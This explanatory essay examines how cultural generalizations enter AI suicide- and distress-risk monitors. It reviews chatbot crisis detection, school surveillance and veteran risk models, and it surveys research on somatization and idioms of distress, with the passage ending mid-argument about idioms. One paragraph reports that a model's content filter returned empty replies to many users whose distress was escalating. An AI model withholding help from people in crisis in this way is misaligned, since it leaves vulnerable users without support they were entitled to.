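# Cultural generalizations in AI risk detection: whether group-specific features reduce or entrench bias

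## What a risk monitor reads and where cultural generalizations enter it

A risk monitor is a system that analyzes a person's writing, speech or records and raises an alert when it rates that person as at risk, most often of suicide, self-harm or serious depression. Chatbot companies, schools and hospitals run such systems on millions of people, who express distress in different ways. One person writes about sadness and worthlessness, another about headaches and a tight chest, and a third uses a phrase that only people from the same town or faith would recognize as a plea for help.

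A cultural generalization is a claim that members of a group tend to express distress in a certain way. Psychiatrists have collected such claims for decades, and the best known is that Chinese patients present depression mainly through bodily complaints. Some designers want to build these claims into risk monitors, arguing that a system trained on the majority's way of talking will overlook people who talk differently. Others object that a monitor designed to look for one form of distress in a group will misread the many members who don't fit the pattern. Either side could be right about a particular system, depending largely on where the system uses the claim.

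### One message through a monitor

Suppose a student writes to a chatbot, "My chest has been heavy for weeks and I can't sleep. Everyone would manage fine without me." A risk monitor takes this message as input, perhaps along with the earlier conversation and the age and country on the account. It turns the input into features, which are measurable properties such as a count of the word "I" or a mention of pain. In older monitors a person chose the features, but a modern neural network forms its own during training, and often nobody can list them.

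The model computes a score from the features, and the message raises an alert if the score is above a threshold the operator has set in advance. A score of 0.31 raises an alert if the threshold is 0.25 but not if it is 0.40, in which case the student never learns that a machine scored the message. Operators rarely choose the threshold on clinical grounds alone, because someone has to spend time on every alert. The systematic review *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents* warns of alert fatigue, in which staff who receive too many warnings stop attending to them. A higher threshold reduces the staff's workload but misses more people at risk. None of the studies in the review had examined where to set the threshold from the point of view of the staff who must answer the alerts.

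Some alerts trigger an automatic response. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a small model scans conversations and shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. It also reacts to fiction about suicide, so a novelist will sometimes see the banner, which does little harm. Other responses require human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. When the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. If the reviewers fail to catch a false alarm, the user's friend or relative is notified, which in some families is much more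 serious than a banner.

### Monitors in use in 2026

Chatbot crisis detection is the newest kind of risk monitoring, and it is spreading. In July, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest* (2026) reported that Meta plans to warn parents when a teenager's conversations with its AI point to suicide risk. School monitors scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle, one of the largest, covers more than 5.8 million students in the United States, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) reviewed the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that ten advertised automated flagging by AI, while only six advertised a team of human reviewers.

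Health-record models score patients from data such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, without using any messages. The best-known is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs every month to identify the patients at highest risk of suicide. The VA also uses language software to search the clinical notes of veterans in specialist trauma care for signs of suicidal thinking (GovExec, 2025).

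Chatbots must also respond to the distress they detect, and they may now be worse at responding than at detecting. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 English conversations in which clinicians and crisis counselors had written the user's side. Each conversation came with a checklist for whether the reply recognized the distress, calmed the situation and pointed to the right help. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognition, 70.3% for pointing to resources and 46.0% for de-escalation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still missed at least one of the resource steps the clinicians had asked for.

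TIME reported the result under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, which overstates the findings. Rein and colleagues coded 200 of the failed cases and found that 77% still named a crisis line or emergency service, while 5.5% offered no route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice. They also tested the models outside the consumer apps, which add some protection. The research organization Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis for an August 2026 report, and found that the apps were safer than the bare models mainly because they showed helpline banners. It also found that newer models handle an obvious crisis much better than those of 2024 and early 2025.

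Testers count a crisis as obvious when it is stated in terms they recognize. *DistressBench* is in English and assumes American crisis services, so its recognition rate doesn't show how a model treats someone who writes in another idiom. It also found, incidentally, that a content filter on one of the models returned an empty reply in 34.2% of the conversations where the user's agitation was escalating, but in 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Such a filter reacts more to how people express themselves than to danger, so if one community voices distress more loudly than another, its members will get empty replies more often.

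### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs. The table below gives invented counts for a monitor of a million users, except that the share of people at risk follows an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

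| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11,185 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 988,515 | 988,815 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people truly at risk whom the monitor flags, here 1,200 of 1,500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag, here 99%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, here 1,200 of 11,185, or about 11%. About nine in ten alerts are false despite the high specificity, because people not at risk far outnumber those at risk. OpenAI makes the same point using the engineering terms recall for sensitivity and precision for positive predictive value. It compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

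A monitor's risk scores are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of the people given a 10% risk, about one in ten should go on to have the outcome.

All four measures can look fine overall but be poor for a minority. Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 people at risk belong to one small community and the monitor flags 60 of them. Its sensitivity is then 40% for that community and 84% for everyone else, but the table still shows 80%. Similarly, a stated risk of 10% can look well calibrated overall when the actual risk is 5% in one group and 15% in another of equal size. To know whether a cultural generalization helps a group, evaluators therefore have to count the errors within that group.

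### When the same sign means different things

The technical name for what most cultural generalizations assert is differential item functioning. The term comes from the study of tests and questionnaires, where an "item" is a single question. Let θ stand for how severe a person's condition really is. A sign, such as mentioning pain or ticking "I feel sad", functions differently in groups A and B if

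P(sign | θ, group A) ≠ P(sign | θ, group B).

Among people who are equally ill, those from one group are more likely to show the sign. The claim about Chinese patients has this form, with bodily complaints as the sign.

Groups may also differ in how common the condition actually is. In that case, P(θ | group), the distribution of severity, differs between groups, but equally ill people show the sign equally often in both. This can produce the same data as a difference in how often equally ill people show the sign. For example, if 15% of group A and 12% of group B mention pain in their messages, either difference could explain the gap.

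Either of two differences between the groups could explain why 15% of group A but only 12% of group B mention pain. Suppose first that 10% of people in both groups are severely depressed, and that 60% of them mention pain in group A but only 30% in group B. Among everyone else, 10% mention pain in both groups. The totals are then 6% + 9% = 15% for group A and 3% + 9% = 12% for group B. Now suppose that 60% of severely depressed people and 10% of others mention pain in both groups, but that severe depression affects 10% of group A and 4% of group B. The totals are again 15% and 12%.

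In the scenario with differential item functioning, a monitor that relies on mentions of pain finds 60% of the severe cases in group A and 30% in group B, so the designer should look for other signs that group B's patients do show. In the other scenario, the monitor finds 60% in both groups, and group B gets fewer alerts because fewer of its members are ill. Flagging more of them to even out the alerts would mostly add false alarms.

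Telling the two apart requires a measure of severity that does not depend on the sign in question, and good ones are scarce. Questionnaire items may function differently across groups, and a clinician may base a diagnosis on the complaint under study. Language models have this problem too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, count insufficient cross-cultural validation among the main unresolved issues in using these models as psychological instruments.

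Even a correct generalization about a group doesn't describe many of its members. In the first world above, four in ten of group A's severe cases never mention pain. A monitor trained to rely on mentions of pain in group A may miss more of these cases than one with no information about the group.

### Five points of entry

A generalization can get into a monitor at five places, and at some of them nobody has to intend it.

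The crudest monitors match text against a word list. A designer who knows that a community uses a certain phrase for despair can add it to the list. But lists also pick up words that are associated with a group and not with distress. Education Week (2021) recalled its 2019 reporting on schools where surveillance software had led staff to flag students for sending files that contained the word "gay". Young people who write about being gay use the word more, so they set off more alerts even if the software doesn't record sexual orientation.

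A group attribute is a more direct input. It is a label, such as race, nationality or autism, that has been recorded, disclosed or inferred. The second version of REACH VET uses 650 predictors, which include demographic, clinical and area-level data, according to *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. A model that receives a group label can weight the same symptom differently in different groups. Designers can sometimes serve a group better without using its label. GovExec's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reported that the VA began adding military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors after critics pointed out that the first REACH VET used retired servicemen as its baseline. The aim was to serve women better, but the new factors can also apply to a man with the same history.

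Designers can also keep the same score but set different thresholds, flagging one group at 0.25 and another at 0.35. Developers do not seem to have deployed thresholds that vary by culture. The closest example in use is REACH VET, whose thresholds vary by location. According to McCarthy's presentation on the program, it identifies the top 0.1% of patients at each local facility, so a score that gets a patient flagged at one hospital may not at another. Lowering a group's threshold catches more members who are at risk but also flags more who are not, whereas a better feature can sometimes reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

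In monitors built on language models, cultural generalizations can enter in a fourth way, through the model's written instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle delusions and distress, instructed a model to read a whole conversation and rate the severity of the user's distress. Adding a sentence saying that users from a certain country tend to describe physical symptoms when they are depressed would make this a cultural instruction. The original wording is not neutral either, because it refers to "self-disclosed emotional and/or psychological distress", and on a literal reading someone who mentions only a heavy chest and sleepless nights has disclosed neither.

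The last point of entry, and the hardest to see from outside, is the training labels. Many monitors learn from examples labelled by people, who bring their own ideas of what distress looks like. Even on narrower questions, experts do not fully agree. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. In *DistressBench*, clinicians agreed least about whether a reply had recognized the user's distress (75.1% of criteria), which Rein and colleagues trace to guidelines that did not specify whether a reply must name the distress or may simply act on it. These clinicians were judging replies, but people who label users' messages face similar gaps. A labeller who believes that a certain community exaggerates its pains can fill them by marking its members' messages as low risk, and the model then learns to do the same. This is label bias, meaning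 error in the recorded outcomes that is larger for some groups than for others. The usual audit misses this error because it compares the model's alerts with those same labels.

A system may contain cultural generalizations even if its designer deliberately left them out. Designers can also add them in several ways, which affect missed cases and false alarms differently. In every case, the test is whether encoding the generalization reduces both kinds of error for the group it describes.

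## Somatization: what the cross-cultural evidence shows

A broader version of the familiar claim about Chinese patients is that East Asian patients express depression mainly through bodily complaints, and Western patients mainly through moods and thoughts. In this context, psychiatrists call the first tendency somatization and the second psychologization. Most of the clinical research compares Chinese patients with white patients in Australia or Canada, so it offers little support for claims about Japan or Korea.

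The idea grew out of observations, from the 1970s on, that people in China rarely seemed to suffer from depression. Ryder, Yang and Heine, in *Somatization vs. Psychologization of Emotional Distress*, cite a 1993 survey of 19,223 people in which only 16 reported ever having had a mood disorder. That would make depression several hundred times rarer than in North America. Either depression was that much rarer in China, or many people there were depressed in a way the surveys did not pick up.

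### Kleinman's neurasthenia patients

In 1980 the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman interviewed 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia, or "weakness of nerves", at a psychiatric clinic in Hunan province. The diagnosis covers exhaustion, poor sleep, headaches and trouble concentrating, and Chinese doctors of the time used it far more often than depression. Kleinman reported in *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982) that 87 of the patients met American criteria for major depression. According to Ryder and colleagues, 90% of these patients gave headaches as a chief complaint, 78% insomnia and 73% dizziness, but only 9% depressed mood. A doctor who waited for patients to mention sadness would have missed most of these cases.

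Kleinman judged that 70% of the depressed patients improved substantially on antidepressants. This fits the new diagnosis, but such drugs can also relieve chronic pain, and 44 of the 100 patients had a chronic pain syndrome. Far fewer patients felt that their difficulties at work or at home had eased. Kleinman thought that for three quarters of the patients, the social meaning and uses of being ill mainly concerned work.

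The study made the generalization famous, but it can't establish a difference between cultures, because Kleinman had no Western patients to compare. He also selected people by a diagnosis based on bodily complaints, so they were bound to have many. The period may have mattered too. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia*, an essay on the project, describes a time when economic reform had just begun and the damage of the Cultural Revolution was still recent. A patient in 1980 may have found it safer to tell a doctor about a headache than about despair and its causes.

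### Three claims under one name

Researchers have used the word "somatization" in several senses, and Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, separate three that matter for depression. In the help-seeking sense, people have both bodily and psychological symptoms but emphasize the bodily ones when they seek help. In the amplification sense, they feel bodily sensations unusually strongly and so report many symptoms that doctors can't explain. In the denial sense, they report only bodily symptoms and deny any psychological distress.

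A man who tells a doctor that his head aches and he can't sleep may only be emphasizing his physical symptoms, or he may be denying his distress. If the doctor asks whether he has been feeling sad, he will say yes in the first case and no in the second, where further questions won't help much. A chatbot that can ask a follow-up question would therefore detect distress well in the first kind of patient and badly in the second, while a monitor that scores a single message could miss it in both.

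In 1991 and 1992, the World Health Organization (WHO) surveyed patients at primary care clinics in 14 countries, including China, India, Turkey, France and the United States. *Somatic symptoms of distress* (Simon, Gater and colleagues, 1996) analyzed 5,438 of these patients and found that people in more distress had more bodily symptoms at every site. The correlation was 0.42 overall and ranged from 0.20 to 0.58 across sites, with no clear pattern by geography or wealth.

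In 1999 Simon and other researchers tested all three senses of somatization in the 1,146 patients in the WHO data who had major depression. When asked why they had come to the doctor, 69% of these patients gave only bodily symptoms, with clinics ranging from 45% in Paris to 95% in Turkey. Half had several unexplained bodily symptoms, and 11% denied psychological symptoms when an interviewer asked directly, but neither figure differed significantly between clinics. The countries therefore differed detectably only in which symptoms patients reported first.

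The symptoms patients mentioned first varied partly with how each health system worked. At clinics where patients had no ongoing relationship with a doctor, the odds of presenting with only bodily symptoms were 1.8 times as high as at clinics where most patients had their own doctor (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). This compares whole clinics, which differ in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that a familiar doctor would change what a particular patient says. But it does make attributing every difference between countries to culture risky.

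The 11% figure for denial is probably too low. A diagnosis of major depression requires low mood or loss of interest, so a patient who denied both could not have entered the sample. Most other studies of this question also begin with people a psychiatrist has already identified, so they share the problem to some degree.

### First complaints and checklists

In *Do the Chinese somatize depression?*, Parker, Cheah and Roy (2001) hoped to find bodily symptoms that could serve as markers of depression in Chinese patients, an aim familiar to designers of risk monitors. They asked 50 depressed Chinese outpatients in Malaysia and 50 depressed white outpatients in Australia which symptom had most encouraged them to seek help. A bodily symptom came first for 60% of the Malaysian patients and 13% of the Australians.

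This contrast, the most striking in the literature, shrank when the patients filled in a checklist of 39 symptoms. In both groups, 64% reported body aches, and insomnia and a heavy chest were also about equally common. The Malaysian patients reported more chest pain (62% against 33%) and more trouble breathing, but the widest differences were in moods and thoughts. For example, 94% of the Australians reported feeling helpless or hopeless, compared with 36% of the Malaysians. On standardized scores, the groups were about 1.3 points apart for psychological symptoms and 0.4 for bodily ones. Parker and colleagues did not find the set of markers they were looking for, since most of the bodily symptoms they tried were common in both groups.

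They also estimated how severe a patient's depression had to be for the patient to have a 50% chance of reporting each symptom. For chest pain, the figure was 3.2 for the Australians and −0.39 for the Malaysians, on a scale where zero is average. Such a difference between groups is called differential item functioning. An Australian who mentions chest pain is probably very depressed, while a Malaysian Chinese patient who mentions it may have only average severity. But the severity scale came from the same 39 answers, so it isn't an independent measure of how ill anyone was.

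Screening for suicide risk by looking for hopelessness could miss patients like those in the Malaysian sample. Few of them reported feeling hopeless, but 84% reported suicidal thoughts, against 54% of the Australians. Yet only 40% of the Malaysians reported "thoughts of death", which is hard to reconcile with the 84%. Some questions may have changed meaning in translation. Parker and colleagues had checked the wording by translating it back into English, but had not checked whether the concepts matched.

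The 13% for Australians also needs some care. These patients were seeing a psychiatrist, and people who get that far have often learned to describe their trouble as a mood. In the WHO's Paris clinic, an ordinary primary care practice, 45% of the depressed patients gave only bodily reasons for coming. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, but the psychiatric setting probably explains part of the contrast with Malaysia, where some of the patients came from primary care clinics.

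### The same patients, asked in three ways

Ryder led a larger comparison, published in 2008, of 175 patients in the Hunan hospital where Kleinman had worked and 107 Canadians of European descent at a Toronto clinic. Each patient answered an open question about what was wrong, then went through a structured interview, and also filled in a questionnaire. The Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms on the open question and in the structured interview, but not on the questionnaire. The difference on the open question shrank markedly when the researchers adjusted for demographics, which left a clear difference only in the structured interview with an unfamiliar clinician. The Canadians reported more psychological symptoms with all three methods, as Yik and Chen (2023) point out in *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*.

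Dere and colleagues later examined the same patients' symptoms one at a time. The table shows the share of each group who volunteered each symptom in answer to the open question.

| Symptom volunteered | Hunan (175 patients) | Toronto (107 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 56.0% | 48.6% |
| Fatigue | 21.1% | 28.0% |
| Pain | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Loss of emotional response | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Hopelessness | 1.1% | 8.4% |

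Only the difference in hopelessness is statistically significant. The Chinese patients brought up depressed mood about as often as the Canadians, and the two groups mentioned pain almost equally often, so this sample gives no reason to weight mentions of pain more heavily in Chinese patients. In the structured interview, too, the Chinese patients reported more depressed mood than their answers on other psychological symptoms would predict. Dere and colleagues concluded that the Canadians' "psychological" style is less about reporting sadness than about elaborating on it, for example with the thought that nothing will ever improve.

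Some bodily symptoms were more common in Toronto. Weight gain affected 16% of the Canadians and 2% of the Chinese patients, and oversleeping affected 18% and 6%. In Parker's study, however, oversleeping was far more common among the Malaysian Chinese than among the Australians. Even "Chinese patients" may be too broad a group for a claim about one symptom, or patients may have understood the two teams' questions differently. *Depression in the Planet’s Largest Ethnic Group*, a 2001 review, had already warned that the literature is hard to interpret because the people described as "the Chinese" are so varied.

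The pattern also depends on the illness. Dere and colleagues describe a follow-up with the same two groups of patients, in which the Chinese patients reported focusing on their bodies more than the Canadian patients did when depressed, but less when anxious. A monitor given only the generalization that Chinese users somatize distress would be wrong about anxiety, at least for patients like these.

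At the same hospital, 9% of Kleinman's patients in 1980 had depressed mood as a chief complaint, and 56% of patients in 2002 volunteered it. Dere and colleagues believe that the accepted way of presenting distress in China changed within a generation, and they note that doctors there now rarely diagnose neurasthenia. They are probably right about the direction, but the figures exaggerate the change because the two studies selected patients and counted complaints differently. Kleinman's patients all had a diagnosis of neurasthenia, whereas the later team accepted anyone with a core symptom of depression or neurasthenia and counted the first four problems each person mentioned. Still, a designer who took the 1980 figures as a lasting fact about Chinese patients would have been badly out of date by 2002.

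### Outside the clinic, and since 2023

Risk monitors mostly read words that people use outside psychiatric consultations. Yik and Chen studied a situation closer to this by asking 152 Chinese students at a Hong Kong university to recall a recent illness and anonymously list up to ten words describing what it was like. Emotion words outnumbered bodily words, by 49% to 18% among students from mainland China and by 38% to 23% among Hong Kong students. If Chinese culture encouraged bodily talk, the mainland students should have used more bodily words, since they identified more strongly with that culture, but they did not.

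The students were describing illness in general, not depression, and Yik and Chen had no Western group, so the result can't show that Chinese students use as many emotion words as anyone else. It does show that they use many when they aren't talking to a doctor. However, *Cross-cultural differences in somatic awareness and interoceptive accuracy* (Ma-Kellams, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which Chinese Americans, talking in English about their relationships and childhoods, used more bodily words than European Americans. Those less acculturated to American life used the most. Using bodily words in that experiment didn't necessarily mean that someone was ill or hiding a feeling.

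Yik and Chen also found many words that were neither clearly somatic nor clearly psychological. *Nanshou*, for instance, can mean feeling physically ill or feeling miserable, depending on the context. Such words made up 14% of the mainland students' answers and 19% of the Hong Kong students'. A monitor that translates Chinese messages into English before scoring them has to pick one meaning. If it picks the physical one, the message will look somatic even though the writer may have meant misery.

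More recent research has mostly compared other groups instead of repeating the contrast between China and the West. Shah, Taneja and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural insights into psychosomatic symptoms, depression, and anxiety*, gave questionnaires to 521 Chinese and 514 Pakistani patients. In their analysis of how symptoms cluster, physical symptoms were more prominent among the Pakistani patients and psychological ones among the Chinese. This difference counts against any rule that treats Asians as one group, but the study doesn't isolate how people express depression, because the samples also included patients with heart disease, diabetes and cancer, who have physical symptoms for other reasons.

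Niwenahisemo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural comparison of somatic-depressive symptom networks in Chinese and Rwandan adolescents*, start from the premise that people in non-Western settings often express distress through physical symptoms. Their comparison can't test that premise because neither China nor Rwanda is a Western country. People from outside East Asia also report bodily complaints. *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults*, a review of research in the United States, cites a study in which participants reported poor sleep and fatigue about twice as often as depressed mood. A similar review, *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, found physical pain in 8 of 14 papers that reported symptoms, but low mood in 12. Most of this literature reports physical symptoms and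 low mood together, though writers who want a contrast tend to emphasize the physical symptoms.

### Why patients lead with the body

The usual explanation for somatization is stigma, meaning that patients talk about headaches because a mental illness would shame their families. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *From culture to symptom*, tested this against the idea that some people feel distress more in the body. They gave 213 students and 281 outpatients in Hunan a somatization questionnaire that separated items about feeling stress in the body from items about how best to understand and talk about distress. People with more traditional values scored higher on both. But only feeling stress in the body was linked to reporting more bodily symptoms of depression, and a preference for keeping feelings private had no such link.

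This counts against the view that people report bodily symptoms only to hide emotional ones. It doesn't rule out stigma, though, because Zhou and colleagues relied on questionnaires, and a person who hides sadness from a doctor may have no reason to hide it on a form. The 2008 comparison is consistent with this, since the difference in bodily symptoms appeared in interviews but not on questionnaires.

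Patients may also choose to report the complaint that gets them treated. According to figures that Dere and colleagues cite, China had about 1.5 psychiatrists per 100,000 people and Canada 12.6, so a Chinese patient was much more likely to find a doctor for headaches than for despair. Yik and Chen mention an older study of Chinese students seeking counseling, who emphasized bodily symptoms in China but not in the United States. If this emphasis were a fixed cultural habit, it would have appeared in both countries. Together with the WHO finding on regular doctors, this is fairly good evidence that people adjust what they say to the help available.

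Other researchers point to differences in attention. In the 2008 comparison, a style of thinking that focuses on daily events rather than inner feelings accounted for part of the difference in bodily symptoms. Difficulty in identifying or describing feelings did not, which undercuts an old and rather condescending theory that Chinese patients lack the words for emotion. In Ma-Kellams's review, East Asians pay more attention to their bodies, but in laboratory tests they judged their own heart rates less accurately than European Americans did. West Africans showed the same combination. She calls the evidence tentative, but it suggests that people sometimes report what their culture leads them to expect from the body rather than what the body is doing. If so, a complaint of a racing heart would be a sincere sign of distress but not reliable evidence of a fast pulse.

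None of these explanations accounts for the larger difference, which is in psychological symptoms and persists on questionnaires. Ryder's team argued in 2008 that the West may be the unusual case, and the data support this. Depressed people in every country of the WHO study commonly went to the doctor with bodily complaints, but the Australian and Canadian patients stand out for how readily they list hopelessness, guilt and self-criticism. Diagnostic manuals written in the West treat these psychological symptoms as the core of depression, which makes patients elsewhere look like somatizers.

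*Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* examined 51,721 UK Biobank volunteers with a history of depression. A standard set of diagnostic questions identified only 51% of them, and it identified Black, South Asian and other Asian participants less often than White participants. Participants from these groups were also less likely to report prolonged sadness or loss of interest. For Black participants, the odds of reporting prolonged sadness were 0.55 times those of White participants. Chinese patients in Hunan, by contrast, volunteered low mood freely. The obvious difference is that they had already gone to a psychiatric clinic.

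### The version that survives

There is very little evidence for the strong claim that Chinese patients deny their feelings and report physical discomfort instead. *Incidence rate and related factors of depression in older adult patients*, a recent clinical paper, still offers it as a possible reason for the low rate of depression in China. The evidence supports the much weaker claim that depressed Chinese patients are more likely than Western ones to mention a bodily complaint first, especially to a clinician they don't know. Most of them will also acknowledge low mood. There is better evidence that Western patients express more hopelessness and self-criticism than Chinese patients with comparable diagnoses.

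A risk monitor that relies on hopeless language may therefore overlook Chinese users even if it interprets complaints such as headaches correctly. How much this matters should depend on what the monitor reads. Clinical notes record conversations with a doctor, where the emphasis on the body was strongest. A message to a chatbot is more like a private questionnaire or an anonymous list of words, where the emphasis was weak or absent. This comparison is an inference, since none of these researchers studied chatbot messages. A student who knows that the school reads everything may also write as guardedly as a patient speaks to a stranger.

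Kleinman, Parker, Ryder and Dere all studied patients, so their results help show how many depressed people a bodily sign would catch, but not how many healthy people it would wrongly flag. This is a further gap, and it matters more for monitors than for psychiatry. Shah and colleagues did include healthy volunteers, among whom the Chinese reported more symptoms than the Pakistanis, although the order was reversed among patients. If healthy people in one group also mention aches and tiredness more often, a monitor that treats those complaints as signs of depression in that group will raise more false alarms there. Its designer would need to know how often healthy people in that group report them.

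## Idioms of distress: knowing a phrase and guessing from a group

Bodily complaints are one kind of idiom of distress, a phrase or behaviour that a community recognizes as an expression of suffering. Idioms can look like the easiest cultural knowledge for designers to build into a risk monitor, because a system can recognize a phrase without knowing the writer's race or nationality.

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idioms of distress" in a 1981 study of Havik Brahmin women in South India. These women had little support outside the household and few chances to complain openly, so they often showed unhappiness indirectly. In *Culture-bound syndromes, idioms of distress, and cultural concepts of distress*, Kaiser and Weaver give the example of a wife who serves lukewarm tea to her husband's guests after a quarrel. The husband may well understand that she is upset, but a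 guest from elsewhere would notice only that the tea is bad.

In 2010, Nichter defined idioms of distress as "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress in local worlds". He wrote that these idioms can convey anything from mild stress to suffering so deep that a person can't function. His examples include refusing medicine, repeatedly asking for diagnostic tests, and smoking more than usual. A monitor that reads only text will miss most of these.

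### Symptoms, syndromes and figures of speech

A symptom is a sign of a condition, such as insomnia in depression, whether or not the person mentions it. Insomnia becomes an idiom of distress when people complain of bad sleep and expect their listeners to understand that something is wrong in their lives, though the same complaint can also describe a symptom.

A cultural syndrome is an ailment that a community recognizes, with a typical set of symptoms. It may serve as an idiom of distress for some sufferers and not for others. In South India, according to Nichter, some women complain of vaginal discharge to convey stress. Others hide the same condition because their neighbours associate it with infidelity, and hiding it distresses them. Public health researchers have found that the complaints make symptom-based algorithms for detecting reproductive infections less useful. A distress monitor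 that relied on the same complaint would miss the women who were too ashamed to mention it.

An idiom of distress can also describe a sensation that the person physically feels. Nichter accepts other researchers' warning that calling such expressions metaphors makes the sensations seem unreal. Punjabis in the English town of Bedford speak of a "sinking heart", which Lane and Smith (2018), in *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain*, describe as both a physical sensation in the chest and a feeling tied to longing for absent family. Clinicians often respond only to the physical part. Lane and Smith cite a study of 142 consultations in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. More than half of the idioms that patients used concerned the head or the heart, and health workers treated these only as physical complaints. A system that read every sinking heart as sadness would make the reverse mistake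 and could overlook heart disease.

### "Thinking too much"

*Kufungisisa* means "thinking too much" in Shona, a language of Zimbabwe. Shona speakers use it for both a symptom and a cause of emotional trouble, and care providers in Harare have built it into their screening. Similar phrases exist in many languages. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 138 publications about them, nearly three quarters of which concerned people from Africa or Southeast Asia. About 35% of the publications treated thinking too much mainly as a symptom, 28% as an illness in its own right and 20% as a cause of other illness.

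The phrase "thinking too much" overlaps loosely with depression and anxiety. In several studies, people who said they thought too much scored higher on questionnaires for both. Participants often applied the phrase to a fictional person with depression, but some applied it to a person with schizophrenia, and others thought the people described had problems but no illness. In Uganda, researchers noted that the thoughts did not centre on sadness or loss of pleasure, as they would in a textbook case of depression. Only about a fifth of the studies that compared the idiom with a diagnosis used a screening questionnaire. Most just pointed out similar symptoms, which is weak evidence of overlap.

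People who say they are "thinking too much" may be in very different situations. Kaiser and colleagues describe grandmothers in Nicaragua who were raising the children of daughters who had emigrated. The grandmothers said they were thinking too much because they worried about their daughters and felt abandoned by them, and a psychiatrist might find nothing to treat. Yet 14 of the 138 publications reported a belief that thinking too much can end in death, including by suicide. A monitor that raised an alert at every use of the phrase would flag many grandmothers with ordinary worries, while one that ignored the phrase could miss someone close to suicide. A monitor would need to use the rest of the message to tell them apart.

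Even a word list for the single idiom "thinking too much" would be hard to complete. In *Thinking Too Much*, Backe, Bosire and colleagues (2021) reviewed 60 sources on sub-Saharan Africa and listed five phrases from Uganda alone. They stress that the meaning varies between neighbouring places and even within one culture.

There is some evidence that asking about idioms improves screening. Kaiser and colleagues report that in Sri Lanka, idioms predicted how well people functioned in daily life, even after accounting for a trauma scale and a depression questionnaire. Daily functioning is a useful test because it is not itself a list of symptoms. Kaiser and Weaver report that adding local idioms to a standard checklist raised its sensitivity to depression and anxiety in a nationally representative sample of Cambodians. Higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that screening improved, though, because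 extra questions also give healthy people more chances to answer yes, which may increase false alarms.

### Nervios

Many Latin Americans describe distress in terms of *nervios*, or nerves. Unlike "thinking too much", this idiom has its own scale of severity, which *Cultural concepts of distress and psychiatric disorders* (Kohrt, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2014) sets out. *Ser una persona nerviosa*, to be a nervous person, is socially acceptable and fairly mild. *Padecer de los nervios*, to suffer from nerves, is more serious. An *ataque de nervios*, or attack of nerves, involves a loss of control after a social shock, sometimes with violence against oneself or others. *Loco*, or madness, is the most severe. A word list with a single entry for "nervios" would lose these distinctions, which a Spanish speaker familiar with the idiom already knows.

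An ataque resembles a panic attack, but a quarrel with someone close typically sets it off, and some people feel relieved afterwards. People also don't always use the word as researchers define it. In one study at an anxiety clinic, all 60 patients said they had experienced an ataque, but only 32 met an eight-symptom checklist for it.

Kohrt and colleagues pooled 45 studies of nervios and other cultural concepts of distress, covering 18,782 people. People who reported one of these concepts had 5.39 times the odds of general psychological distress (95% confidence interval 4.71 to 6.17), and the studies agreed closely on this. Results for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) varied widely, so the idioms seem to indicate distress more reliably than they indicate a particular disorder. Only 27% of the studies reached medium quality and none exceeded it. The better studies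 found weaker links with psychiatric disorders, so the pooled results may make the idioms look more informative than they are.

### What a phrase reveals and what membership reveals

Recognizing a phrase a person has used takes knowledge of a language, whereas expecting the phrase because of who the person is means inferring from their group membership. Both draw on the same research, and a designer could call either "culturally aware", but they give a monitor very different evidence.

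Suppose that a community has 1,000 members, of whom 100 are seriously distressed. Suppose also that 40 of these 100 use a certain idiom, and that 99 of the other 900 do. These invented counts give the same odds ratio that Kohrt and colleagues found:

(40 × 801) / (60 × 99) ≈ 5.39

Of the 139 people who use the idiom, 40 (29%) are distressed, compared with 60 (7%) of the 861 who don't use it. If a monitor's only information is that someone belongs to the community, its best estimate of the chance that they are distressed is 10%. The person's use of the phrase nearly triples that estimate, but the group's tendency to use it adds nothing until somebody does.

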